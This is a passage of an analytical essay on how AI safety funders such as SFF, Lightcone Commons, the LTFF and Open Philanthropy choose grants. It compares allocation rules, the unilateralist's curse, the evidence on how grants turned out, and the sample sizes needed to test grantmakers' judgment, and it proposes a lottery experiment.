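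Each recommender then chooses applications to evaluate and enters a marginal value function for each, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and was a recommender in 2021, described three settings for the curve in that round. Recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the number of dollars that would be useful at all, and how the curve bends between those two points. By default it was a straight line. If the first dollar is worth v and the project can use X dollars, then after x dollars the next one is worth

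v(1 − x/X)

Suppose a recommender has enough money to fund every project until its next dollar is worth 4. If two projects' first dollars are each worth 10, the one that can use $100,000 would get $60,000 and the one that can use $1 million would get $600,000. Applicants therefore gain a lot by persuading a recommender that they could spend more. Mowshowitz told future applicants to ask for lots of money, and said that the recommenders had tried to correct for this effect but clearly hadn't done so fully.

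The recommenders meet to discuss the applications and revise their curves. In 2021 they met four times, for hours each time, and the software highlighted where they disagreed. Tallinn sets a similar curve for each recommender, which shows how much he values the next dollar given on that person's advice. In the 2021 round, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential.

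Finally, the software allocates the money using an algorithm that cycles through the recommenders (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In 2021, each turn moved $1,000 to the application that ranked highest on that recommender's curve, given what the application had already received, until the money ran out. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, Tallinn could also adjust the final amounts.

For 2026, SFF planned a main round with twelve recommenders, six in a general track, three in a freedom track and three in a fairness track. It also planned separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, and expected to give $20–40 million in total.

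### Averaging compared with taking turns

Suppose three recommenders have $10,000 each, and two projects could each use $30,000. The recommenders value a dollar to project A at 9, 1 and 1, and a dollar to project B at 5, 5 and 5. For simplicity, these values don't fall as the projects receive money.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value | 3.7 | 5 |
| Money if the funder follows the average | $0 | $30,000 |
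| Money if the recommenders take turns | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Averaging puts B first and gives A nothing. With turn-taking, the recommender who values A at 9 spends every turn on it, so A gets the first $1,000 if that person goes first. The other two fund B. The result would have been the same if the other two had thought A was harmful and valued it at −5 instead of 1.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) used both rules in its two most recent completed rounds. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated extra participant whose curves are the average of everyone else's. This simulated recommender accounted for about 9% of the money in 2024 and 10% in 2025.

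The two rules sometimes led to different choices. In 2024, Pour Demain, The Future Society and Columbia University's History Lab got money only from the simulated recommender. In 2025, a research group called PIBBSS got just over $1 million, nearly all of it from the three recommenders in the freedom track and none from the simulated one (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). A recommender with a zero in these tables may still have liked the project, since someone else may have funded it first.

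That possibility creates an incentive to be dishonest. Suppose two recommenders have $10,000 each and the same first choice, a project that needs $10,000. If both are honest, each pays $5,000 and has $5,000 left for their second choice. If one pretends to dislike the project, the other pays for all of it, and the dishonest recommender can spend the full $10,000 on their second choice. Mowshowitz reported that the recommenders in 2021 cooperated instead. After four rounds at SFF, he wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that gaming the process is possible but would be obvious to the others.

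### Lightcone Commons

The S-process is now spreading to other donors. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform where funders and evaluators each rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can also rank the evaluators they would trust with their money. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop SFF's software.

When several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one evaluator directs $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another directs $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. The first evaluator pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the last $50,000 alone. This has much the same effect as taking turns, if people with larger budgets give more on each turn.

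The platform planned a round every three months and expected to distribute $15–25 million in the first. It tentatively listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures, and about $2 million each from the LTFF and the ARM Fund. Donors who had used separate procedures would then share a pool of evaluators.

Two of the seven evaluators confirmed for that round, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. Their judgments may be less independent than those of two strangers.

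Evaluators also receive 2% of the money that funders give on their advice. This pays for work that was hard to fit around a job, but it rewards evaluators for persuading funders, whether or not they are right. It also gives them a reason to recommend spending the money now. In SFF's 2021 round, recommenders could put money into a "hold" option, which saved it for a later round, but an evaluator on commission would earn nothing by recommending that.

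SFF and Lightcone Commons also differ in how many people look at each application. In the comments on Habryka's post, a participant familiar with SFF's rules explained that its recommenders must at least skim every application in a round, though they evaluate only some. Habryka wanted to drop that requirement. Dropping it would give evaluators more time for promising projects, but the one person who would have been enthusiastic about an unfamiliar applicant might never see the application.

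### The cost of following the keenest judge

A project's strongest supporter may have seen something that the others missed, or may have made the largest mistake in its favor. If several people judge a project and their errors are independent, the highest estimate will usually be too high. On average, the highest of three estimates overstates the project's value by 0.85 standard deviations of one judge's error, and the highest of six by 1.27.

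The table also shows how often the better of two projects would win if their merit differed by one standard deviation. It assumes that each judge has a reliability of 0.2, as in the earlier examples.

| Judges | Average overestimate by the keenest judge | Better project wins on its highest estimate | Better project wins on its average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 68% | 73% |
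| 6 | 1.27 | 71% | 81% |

Extra judges help under both rules, but much less when the funder follows the highest estimate, because that rule ignores what the other judges know. The S-process is somewhat less extreme, since a project with six supporters usually gets more money than a project with one.

The overestimate is larger for projects that are harder to judge, so it can change how projects rank. Suppose two projects are both worth 5, and six people estimate the value of each. If a typical error is 1 for the familiar project and 3 for the unfamiliar one, the highest estimates will average about 6.3 and 8.8, which gives the unfamiliar project an advantage. That could offset some of reviewers' caution toward risky work, but it would also help an application that is hard to judge because it is vague.

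Averaging is better in these examples because every judge is equally well informed. If only one of six people can recognize an excellent project, its average score won't make it stand out. Funding it on that person's support makes sense if lone supporters are right often enough. Suppose a project is worth 100 if its supporter is right and nothing if they are wrong, and the money would otherwise go to something worth 5. The supporter needs to be right just over 5% of the time. If the project would be worth −20 when the supporter is wrong, they need to be right about 21% of the time.

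### When the project could do harm

The problem is worse for projects that could do harm. If any one of several people can fund a project alone, the person who most underestimates the danger decides whether it goes ahead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a project's true value is −1, judges' estimates are typically off by 1, and their errors are independent. If each judge funds the project when their own estimate is above zero, adding judges makes it more likely that at least one will fund it.

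| People who could fund it | Chance that at least one does | Chance that their average estimate is above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 4% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 87% | under 0.1% |

SFF's main round has twelve recommenders, who can fund applications outside their own tracks. If money were plentiful, a positive estimate would be enough for a recommender to fund a project, and the chance that at least one of the twelve would fund the harmful project would be 87%. If each recommender had better uses for the money and would fund only projects they valued above 1, that chance would fall to 24%.

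Money was plentiful in 2021. The round that Mowshowitz took part in distributed $9.6 million, and he wrote that any one recommender, given all of it, would have returned a substantial part to the donors. An applicant mostly had to convince someone that their project was better than nothing. But in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) reported an abundance of worthy causes in the 2024 round and even more strong applications in 2025. The curse was therefore probably weaker in those rounds, though not because of any change to the rule. It could return if new donors arrive faster than good projects.

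In 2021 the main protection against grants that some recommenders considered harmful was persuasion. Other recommenders initially wanted to fund several such organizations, but many of those organizations ended up with nothing. At first, any recommender could also keep a grant off the public list, though the money would still be paid. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power because not using it would seem to endorse the grant.

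SFF now lets recommenders publicly disendorse a grant. They did so for one of the 80 organizations on the 2024 list and two of the 88 on the 2025 list. They may have rarely seen serious harm in a funded project, or few may want to criticize a colleague's choice in public. In Lightcone Commons, no funder or evaluator can block another's grant.

A group of recommenders may also learn less about a project's possible harms than about its possible benefits. A recommender who likes the project has a reason to keep studying it, while a skeptic can use those hours to find something better to fund. Mowshowitz, for example, first thought that Ought, a nonprofit building research tools on the language model GPT-3, was doing harmful work, and he wanted to stop others from funding it. After hearing their reasons, he came to think the work was probably worthwhile, but he was still confused about what Ought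 did. He knew he wouldn't fund it himself, so he mostly stopped investigating to save time.

Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values that everyone could see, so that each person could decide whether to change their own curve in response. He also suggested first funding the projects that most recommenders would support, so that nobody has to spend their own budget on obvious choices. Giving everyone a veto would prevent more harm, but it would bring back the need for consensus that the S-process was meant to avoid. Mowshowitz thinks people are generally too ready to stop one another from acting.

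### One recommender's account

Turn-taking should help unusual projects, since they need only one supporter. Surprisingly, Mowshowitz thought that conventional applicants did well in the 2021 round. Organizations with a clear story about their impact had an advantage, as did those that fitted an established cause and had links to effective altruism. Most of the money went to organizations whose applications had explicit effective altruist branding. Vague doubts about an applicant's competence could greatly reduce its chances.

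He blamed a lack of time more than the formula. The recommenders had many applications to review and other jobs to do, so they relied on existing impressions and on people they trusted. He said that some applicants got six- or seven-figure grants after remarkably little investigation. He lost his own notes on one proposal, decided against funding it, and later worried that he had relied too much on other people's impressions.

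This is one participant's account of six recommenders in a single round. Mowshowitz says he has deep disagreements with effective altruism, and another recommender might have described the same decisions as sensible. He also doesn't compare the success rates of insiders and outsiders. If most of the strong applications came from effective altruist organizations, most of the money would have gone to them even without favoritism.

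However, some of the problem seems to have lasted. Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still wrote that relying heavily on rules of thumb was inevitable. A process that needs only one person's enthusiasm can still miss an outsider if nobody has time to learn enough about them.

### Golden tickets and champions

A few other funders let one person overrule a group. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has given reviewers of anonymous applications a "golden ticket", which secures funding for one proposal whatever the other reviewers think. With only one ticket, a reviewer has to save it for a favorite. A recommender's budget also lets one person choose what gets funded, but it can be spread over dozens of projects, so a grant from a recommender may reflect much weaker enthusiasm. Such schemes show that some funders worry about committees missing unusual ideas, but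 they aren't evidence that the tickets find better projects.

Venture capital firms use a similar rule. In *Catching Outliers* (2021), the finance researchers Andrey Malenko, Ramana Nanda and colleagues reported that major firms often let a single partner champion an early-stage investment. The firms said they wanted to catch outliers. The same firms used more conventional majority voting for later-stage investments.

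This fits the arithmetic above. A start-up can return a hundred times the money invested, but the firm can't lose more than it put in, so a champion can be wrong most of the time and still be worth following. Later investments have less room to grow, so mistakes are harder to make up for. The pattern shows what experienced investors believe, but not whether champions' deals do better than the ones a majority would have chosen.

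An AI safety funder could apply the same distinction. It could let one enthusiast approve a project whose failure would do little harm beyond wasting the grant, such as the mathematician's theory of agents, but require broader agreement for a public campaign that might backfire.

The ARPA-E study is still the closest evidence about results. It found that low-scoring projects did about as well as the others, though the estimate is imprecise. But a director had chosen each of those projects after reading all the reviews, whereas in the S-process the recommender who is enthusiastic about a project can also be the one who decides to fund it.

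### How well regrantors choose

Manifund's regrantors and SFF's speculators have more independence than recommenders because they can act without waiting for a group discussion. No published study seems to have compared the results of regrantors' grants with those of similar grants that a group chose. But SFF's public lists allow a limited check on speculators, since the lists show both the early grant and the amount later recommended in the round. If the early grant was larger, the organization kept the difference.

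| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Early money to organizations on the list | $4.8M | $7.7M |
| Part of it above what the round recommended | $0.85M (18%) | $0.59M (8%) |
| Organizations with early grants of $100,000 or more | 11 | 24 |
| Those for which the round recommended less | 5 | 5 |

So the recommenders usually endorsed at least as much as the speculators had given. That was easy for the smallest grants, since many were only $10,000 or $20,000. The recommenders endorsed less than the early grants for 10 of the 35 organizations that had received at least $100,000. One grant, to a lab at the Australian National University, accounts for more than half of the 2024 excess. The lab had received $480,000, and the recommenders endorsed $32,000.

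These figures probably make speculators look better than they were, because the lists leave out organizations that got an early grant but no recommendation. Nearly every application in a round had an early grant, so there could be many such organizations. Knowing that someone they respected had already funded an organization may also have influenced the recommenders. The recommenders could also be wrong, in which case the speculator who gave $480,000 may have made a good decision.

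Lightcone Commons plans to build this comparison into regranting. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into their budget. Grantors therefore run out of money unless others later support the projects they chose. Habryka encourages funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose grants turn out well, and to partly reimburse grantors for projects that nearly succeeded in the round.

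This protects donors against a careless grantor, but it measures agreement with other evaluators rather than the good a project did. A grantor who wants to keep their budget has a reason to predict what the evaluators will like. The best argument for regranting is the projects that only this grantor would have funded, but those are the ones that shrink their budget. A funder could reduce this problem by refilling part of each budget regardless of the evaluations, and by asking someone else to judge the unpopular grants a few years later.

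### What studies of averaged scores can say about these rules

Findings about individual reviewers matter more when one person's support is enough to fund a grant than when a panel decides. A panel can average out some of the error from one member's unreliable scores or bias toward acquaintances, whereas a regrantor acts on all of it.

Findings about the benefit of adding reviewers don't apply to recommenders. Going from three reviewers to twelve makes their average score more accurate, while the same increase in recommenders gives each project more chances to find a supporter, which helps both neglected projects and harmful ones. The size of this effect depends on how much the recommenders differ. If they all made the same errors, a project that one of them wrongly rejected would be unlikely to get support from the rest. Tallinn tries to choose people with varied perspectives and uses some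 randomness in the selection.

Turn-taking also might not remove the penalties that panels impose on unusual work. Suppose six people judge each proposal, and an ordinary proposal gets an average estimate of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its highest estimate will be about 6.3. In the medical school experiment, the most novel proposals got lower scores, but evaluators disagreed about them no more than usual. If novelty lowers every estimate by half a point, the highest will be about 5.8, still below the ordinary proposal's. In the other experiment, reviewers disagreed more about risky proposals. With the same half-point penalty but a standard deviation of 1.5, a risky proposal's highest estimate will be about 6.4, slightly above the ordinary one's. Like a rule that rewards disagreement, turn-taking could therefore help risky projects while doing little for novel ones.

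Discussion may matter as much as the formula. Reviewers who saw lower scores tended to reduce their own, so a skeptical group could talk a project's only supporter out of funding it before the software allocates any money. Recommenders have both initial and final versions of their curves, so SFF could check how often this happens by running the software on the initial curves and seeing which projects lost funding during the discussions. Following those projects for a few years could then show whether recommenders had talked each other out of mistakes or out of good grants.

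## What the records of AI safety funders can and cannot show

A check like that depends on what a funder wrote down when it made its grants and on whether anyone looked at the results later. AI safety funders have published a fair amount about which grants they made and much less about how those grants turned out. The people who judged the results had usually chosen the grants themselves.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's figures

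From March 2022 to March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. It funded 30% of applications, up from 16% in 2020, when it made 34 grants.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report a higher acceptance rate for January 2022 to April 2023. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications, or 50.0% excluding desk rejections (applications turned down at a first look), which implies that it desk-rejected about a quarter of applications. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) reported an acceptance rate of 54% for late 2021, also excluding desk rejections.

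The slightly different dates don't explain the gap between 30% and 37.4%. The fund averaged 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, or about 1,190 over the sixteen months. It paid out 327 grants in that time, equal to 28% of the applications. The 37.4% probably leaves out pending or withdrawn applications. Comparing the LTFF's success rate with NIH's therefore requires knowing which applications each of them counts.

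The public list of grants is also incomplete. In the same sixteen months, 52 grantees asked the fund not to publish a report on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million, or about 12% of the money paid out.

Asya Bergal became the fund's chair in February 2021. When she announced in 2023 that she was stepping down, she described how the fund had coped with the growth in applications. She thought it had turned from a lively forum into a "solitary grantmaking machine". Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. By default, only one of them looked at each application, and Bergal gave a second opinion. The fund may therefore have only one considered score for many of these grants, which isn't enough to calculate how well its managers agreed.

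She had also stopped requiring detailed public write-ups, because managers were overwhelmed with applications and she cared more about making good grants than about adding to public knowledge. This is defensible for one fund, since its managers do all the work of a write-up and other funders get much of the benefit. But if every fund does the same, there will be little public information for anyone to learn from.

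Bergal named several grants she considered great, including early support for the training program MATS, and said she had no particular reason to think the quality of the fund's grants had declined. But without systematic follow-up, she might not have noticed a decline.

The fund has also had a brief outside review, Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. The charity's researchers spent about ten working days on each organization, including planning and correspondence. They concluded that the LTFF had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but that it needed to record more and better reasoning. They recommended the fund to donors. They also examined a fund run by Longview Philanthropy and found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund over the other. The review mostly assessed procedures, so it doesn't show whether the grants worked.

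### Who judged the results

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the closest thing to an outside audit of the LTFF's results. Sempere, who later ran the experiment with six researchers, reviewed 23 grants from two rounds, at least two years after the fund made them. He skipped another five because he saw a conflict of interest.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
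| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%, but in his table, 48% of the grants and 41% of the money went to projects that did at least as well as expected. If all six unclear projects succeeded, the share of grants would be 74%. Even if 48% is the right figure for these 23 grants, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 67%.

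Sempere worked alone and mostly relied on short searches of Google and two forums, so he was partly measuring how visible each project was. When he followed up on some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found they had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. One of his two public examples is a community center in Moscow that received $50,000. He doesn't read Russian and relied on the organizer's account, which said the grant had kept the center running until it could support itself. The other is Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles's average views had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't tell whether the viewers went on to do anything about AI.

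"More successful than expected" is also an awkward measure for comparing grants, because a modest project can beat low expectations while doing less good than an ambitious one that disappoints. Sempere at first found the success rate disappointing, then suggested it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. As with NSF's small grants, a single success rate can't distinguish how much risk a fund takes from how well it chooses grants.

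The fund itself later described outcomes for a handful of grants in *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. A student whose master's degree the fund supported had published several papers and been admitted to four of the six PhD programs he applied to. Another grantee had used $1,500 of computing time to finish a paper and a benchmark. These are real results, but they show that people completed what they set out to do, not that AI became safer.

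Judging the value of the work was harder. The LTFF had funded independent research on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Zhang thought research on these tools, by independent researchers and by the AI company Anthropic, was among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft and strongly disagreed about the independent work, arguing that Anthropic's was much more valuable. Zhang found the objection plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the expertise to settle it. If two informed people can't agree on the value of finished work, any outcome score is likely to be very noisy.

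One person's verdict on a grant can also change. In early 2022, Zhang recommended $200,000 for Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. He felt shaky about the grant at first, then really good about it. By June 2023, Bergal and colleagues recorded that he had become more confused about its value. The project was doing about as well as he had expected or a little better, but money had become scarcer, so he thought the grant's opportunity cost was higher.

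Other funders have published less of this kind. Open Philanthropy wrote that its early commitment to AI safety had contributed to greater awareness of the risks by 2023. That may well be true, but many other things raised awareness that year, and a funder's own account of its successes doesn't show what would have happened without the funder. Neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund nor Manifund seems to have published a systematic review of how its grants turned out.

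### Forecasts by grant investigators

The most useful quantitative record is Open Philanthropy's record of its forecasts. Investigators who recommended a grant could add predictions, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would open offices in two more countries by a certain date. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 of these predictions across all of the funder's causes. Investigators had scored 743 of them as true or false.

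He used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. About half of the predicted events happened, so someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Open Philanthropy's average was 0.217.

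The investigators' forecasts carried information, even though that improvement looks small. Prieto also reports a resolution of 0.037, which measures how far the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. The maximum here is 0.25, so the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in outcomes. That is equivalent to a correlation of a little under 0.4, compared with 0.09 between NIH scores and citations.

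The comparison is biased in the investigators' favor. It is much easier to predict whether a charity will hire two people by June than how often scientists will cite its work. The investigators also chose which questions to answer, and they usually scored their own predictions. Some predictions were about what the funder would do, such as an 80% chance of wanting to renew a grant, and an investigator could get that right even if they were too fond of the grantee.

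Investigators were reasonably well calibrated overall, meaning things they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. The exception was predictions above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those. Most forecasts took seconds or minutes, so investigators might do better with more effort. Prieto's main figures don't give separate results for AI safety or show whether grants with better forecasts did more good.

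### How many grants a test needs

Suppose a fund wants to know whether its scores predict results. It picks a number for how well each grant turned out and calculates the correlation with the scores. A small sample can produce a correlation by luck, or hide a real one. The usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and to require 80% power, meaning that if the correlation is real, the study would detect it four times out of five. The number of grants needed is then

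n = 3 + (2.80/z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

Here r is the true correlation, and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 for the 80% power. For r = 0.3, z is about 0.31. Dividing 2.80 by z and squaring the result gives 82, and adding 3 gives 85, so the fund needs about 85 grants.

| True correlation | Grants needed | Time at 20 grants a year | Time at 232 grants a year |
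|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 | 4 years | 4 months |
| 0.2 | 194 | 10 years | 10 months |
| 0.1 | about 780 | 39 years | 3.4 years |

The last two columns use the numbers of grants that the LTFF and Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, and leave out the wait for results. At its busiest pace, the LTFF would have taken about three years to make 780 grants. With Sempere's 23 grants, a correlation would have had to be about 0.56 to have the same chance of being detected, which is far higher than we would expect from the NIH studies.

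These are best cases because they assume that the fund knows how every application turned out, that it measures results without error, and that no single grant dominates the results.

If two judges of the outcomes agree only moderately, with a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 will look like 0.21. If the fund supports the top 37.4% of applications by score and can follow only those, it also loses most of the variation in scores. The table shows how the first row above changes, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

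| What the fund can observe | Correlation it would see | Grants needed |
|---|---|---|
| All applications, exact results | 0.30 | 85 |
| All applications, results judged with reliability 0.5 | 0.21 | about 170 |
| Funded applications only, exact results | 0.17 | about 270 |
| Funded applications only, results judged with reliability 0.5 | 0.12 | about 540 |

So even if a fund's scores were quite informative, it might need over 500 grants to show this. The lack of data on rejected applications matters more here than the noise in the outcomes.

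Hits-based giving makes it even harder to tell whether review scores predict success. If only one grant in twenty is a great success, a sample of 85 would include about four, and the conclusion could change if one of them had gone to a different applicant. Even if 7.5% of the better-scored half of grants were great successes, compared with 2.5% of the other half, the fund would need about 600 grants to detect the difference. Ranking the grants from best to worst instead of estimating their value would make the results less sensitive to extreme values, but it would ignore how much more important the best grant was than the second best.

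### When the standard changes

A score may not mean the same thing from year to year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* gives its threshold as 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that. The threshold rose because the fund had less money. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the threshold peaked around September 2023 and had returned to roughly its early 2023 level by the time of their report.

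Each increase narrows the range of scores among funded grants, which weakens the correlation further. The fund also became stricter about research into the inner workings of AI models, partly because that research had gone well and attracted other funders. If a +3 went to a different kind of project in 2024 than in 2022, the fund has to study each period separately, and each period needs the full sample size.

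LTFF scores have a further weakness for this purpose. Managers mainly wanted to know whether an application would clear the threshold, so they scored less carefully when the answer was obvious. The difference between a +4 and a +5 may therefore mean very little, even though a fund would most expect its biggest successes to come from grants with scores this high.

An outsider who had only the average scores would also miss how one manager's enthusiasm could affect a decision. Zhang and colleagues explain that the fund tended to support projects when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral. They describe a $99,330 grant to maintain websites and other services for the AI safety community. The manager in charge strongly supported it, while two others who examined it in detail weren't convinced that it was good enough. The grant passed in a vote.

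The higher bar that the fund adopted at the end of 2022 allows one comparison. Bergal and colleagues calculated that it would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier that year, so the fund could check whether those grants did worse than the other 72%. At the fund's pace in 2022, that would be about 58 grants against 150. If around half of grants succeed, a comparison of that size would reliably detect a gap of about 22 percentage points in success rates, but could easily miss a smaller one. Even a rough answer would be worth getting before the records are scattered.

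According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) intend to give away its remaining balance in late 2026. The fund's archive is nearly complete, and its managers no longer have to worry about how an unflattering result would affect fundraising. They could share application scores, including those of rejected applicants, with outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

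### AI safety money awarded through agency-style review

Some AI safety money has gone through competitions more like NIH's. If funders could compare the grants from these competitions with discretionary ones, they would have direct evidence about which approach works better in this field.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, ran the first large grant competition for AI safety research in 2015, with money mostly from Elon Musk. It asked for short proposals for research on keeping AI beneficial, then invited some applicants to submit fuller ones, which a panel of outside experts reviewed. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 of them, about one in eight, won awards totaling around $7 million. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million because there were more good proposals than the original budget could cover.

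The National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program was closer to the agency model. Open Philanthropy helped pay for it, but NSF ran its normal merit review, in which outside scientists assess each proposal and a program officer recommends whether to fund it. The first awards, in 2023, totaled $10.9 million.

The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025, with a board of outside experts that includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It announced its first 60 projects in early 2026. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, concentrates on academic research and gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025.

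None of these programs, as it stands, can be fairly compared with discretionary grants. They mostly fund established academics with defined research projects, whereas the LTFF often paid individuals to change careers or start something new. If the academics published more papers, that would reflect who was funded rather than how the grants were chosen. The awards also differed in year, size and amount of competition, and the newest projects have barely had time to produce anything.

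The records also cover few grants. Suppose someone matched each of the 37 grants from 2015 with a discretionary grant of the same size, topic and age. If success rates were around 50%, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 33 percentage points or more. With 60 pairs, the difference would still have to be at least about 26 points.

More than a decade has passed since the 2015 competition, so judges could now assess what the winners achieved and what became of the ideas the panel rejected. If the institute still has the applications and scores, the comparison would be evidence about how well panels choose AI safety projects. But rejected applicants who found no other money may have dropped their ideas, so a difference in results would partly reflect the effect of the grants, not just the panel's judgment.

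The comparison would be more direct if both kinds of judge looked at the same applications. For its next round, the Alignment Project could ask applicants for permission to show their proposals to a few grantmakers from private funds. Before the awards were announced, the grantmakers would write down which proposals they would support. Researchers could then compare the winners the grantmakers had picked with those they hadn't. Both groups would have had the same sort of grant from the same program, though the comparison wouldn't capture what an investigator learns from months of conversation.

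### A test that a fund could afford

A single fund could test its own judgment in a similar way. The LTFF's successor would be a natural candidate, since EA Funds intends it to make fast, early-stage grants and tolerate failure. Suppose a fund has 300 applications a year left after removing the hopeless ones.

The first step is the duplicate scoring suggested earlier. Two people chosen at random score each application independently before they discuss it. They use the whole scale carefully, even for applications that will obviously succeed or fail, because the analysis needs those differences in score. The software then reveals both scores, and the fund discusses the application and decides as it normally would, keeping the original scores unchanged.

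With 300 pairs of scores, the fund could estimate the agreement between its judges to within about 0.1. It could do this as soon as the round ended, without waiting to see how the projects turned out.

Each scorer also records a few forecasts. One could be about a milestone, such as a 60% chance that the researcher will release the planned dataset by a given date. Another could be about value, such as a 10% chance that, after three years, outside judges will rank the project in the top tenth of its year's grants. A third should be about harm. The fund should avoid forecasts about its own behavior, and someone other than the forecaster should decide whether each forecast came true.

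Milestones would provide the earliest evidence of how accurate the forecasts are. If a correlation near 0.4 is typical, as it was at Open Philanthropy, about 50 grants would be enough to detect it. If milestone forecasts turned out to be accurate but forecasts of value didn't, the fund would learn that its managers can predict who will finish a project but not how valuable the project will be.

The last part is a lottery among borderline applications. The fund decides in advance which scores count as borderline, say an average between 2 and 3. It removes any application that a manager thinks could do real harm, because a random draw is a bad way to decide those. Suppose 60 applications remain and the fund can pay for 30. The investigators mark the 30 they would have chosen, and then the fund draws lots.

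Choosing winners by random draw lets the fund test whether its grants make a difference. Winners and losers were equally promising on average before the draw, so a later gap between them is an estimate of what the money achieved. Some losers may have found money elsewhere, which would shrink the gap, but that is also useful for a funder to know.

The marks can be used to test the investigators' judgment. About 15 of the 30 winners will be projects the investigators wanted, and about 15 will be projects they would have rejected. All 30 will have had the same kind of grant, so if the favorites do better, the investigators know something that the scores don't capture. The ARPA-E and fellowship studies couldn't make this comparison cleanly because staff had decided who got the money.

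After three years, a single fund would have about 45 favorites and 45 others, and could reliably detect a difference in their success rates only if it were at least 30 percentage points. Five similar funds that pooled their results could detect a difference of about 13 points. They would need to agree on the questions and the judges beforehand, because results would be hard to combine if each fund defined its own.

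The lottery should reduce the quality of funded work only slightly, because these applications have nearly equal scores from the fund. Funds already know roughly which applications are borderline. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers gave a fictionalized list of applications they had narrowly accepted or rejected. A fund could let an investigator remove one or two borderline applications they feel strongly about from the draw each round, as long as it records the removals and leaves those applications out of the comparison.

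The work is manageable. Half an hour for each second score would take 150 hours a year, and ten minutes of forecasting per application by each scorer would take another 100. Judging the results would take 600 hours if two outsiders each spent two hours per project on 150 projects, including some that the fund had rejected. At $100 an hour, the 850 hours would cost $85,000, which is under 1% of what the LTFF gave away in its busiest year but about 7% of what it gave in 2025. A fund with the smaller budget could judge a random sample of projects or ask a larger funder to pay.

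The judges should see what each project produced without seeing its scores, its forecasts or whether it was anyone's favorite. If two of them judged every project independently, the fund could measure how much they disagree and then work out how many more grants it needs.

A fund should also decide in advance what it would do with the results. If the investigators' favorites did no better than the rest after several hundred draws, it could keep using the lottery for borderline cases and spend the time saved on finding better applicants. If the favorites did much better, it would have good reason to give those investigators more discretion.
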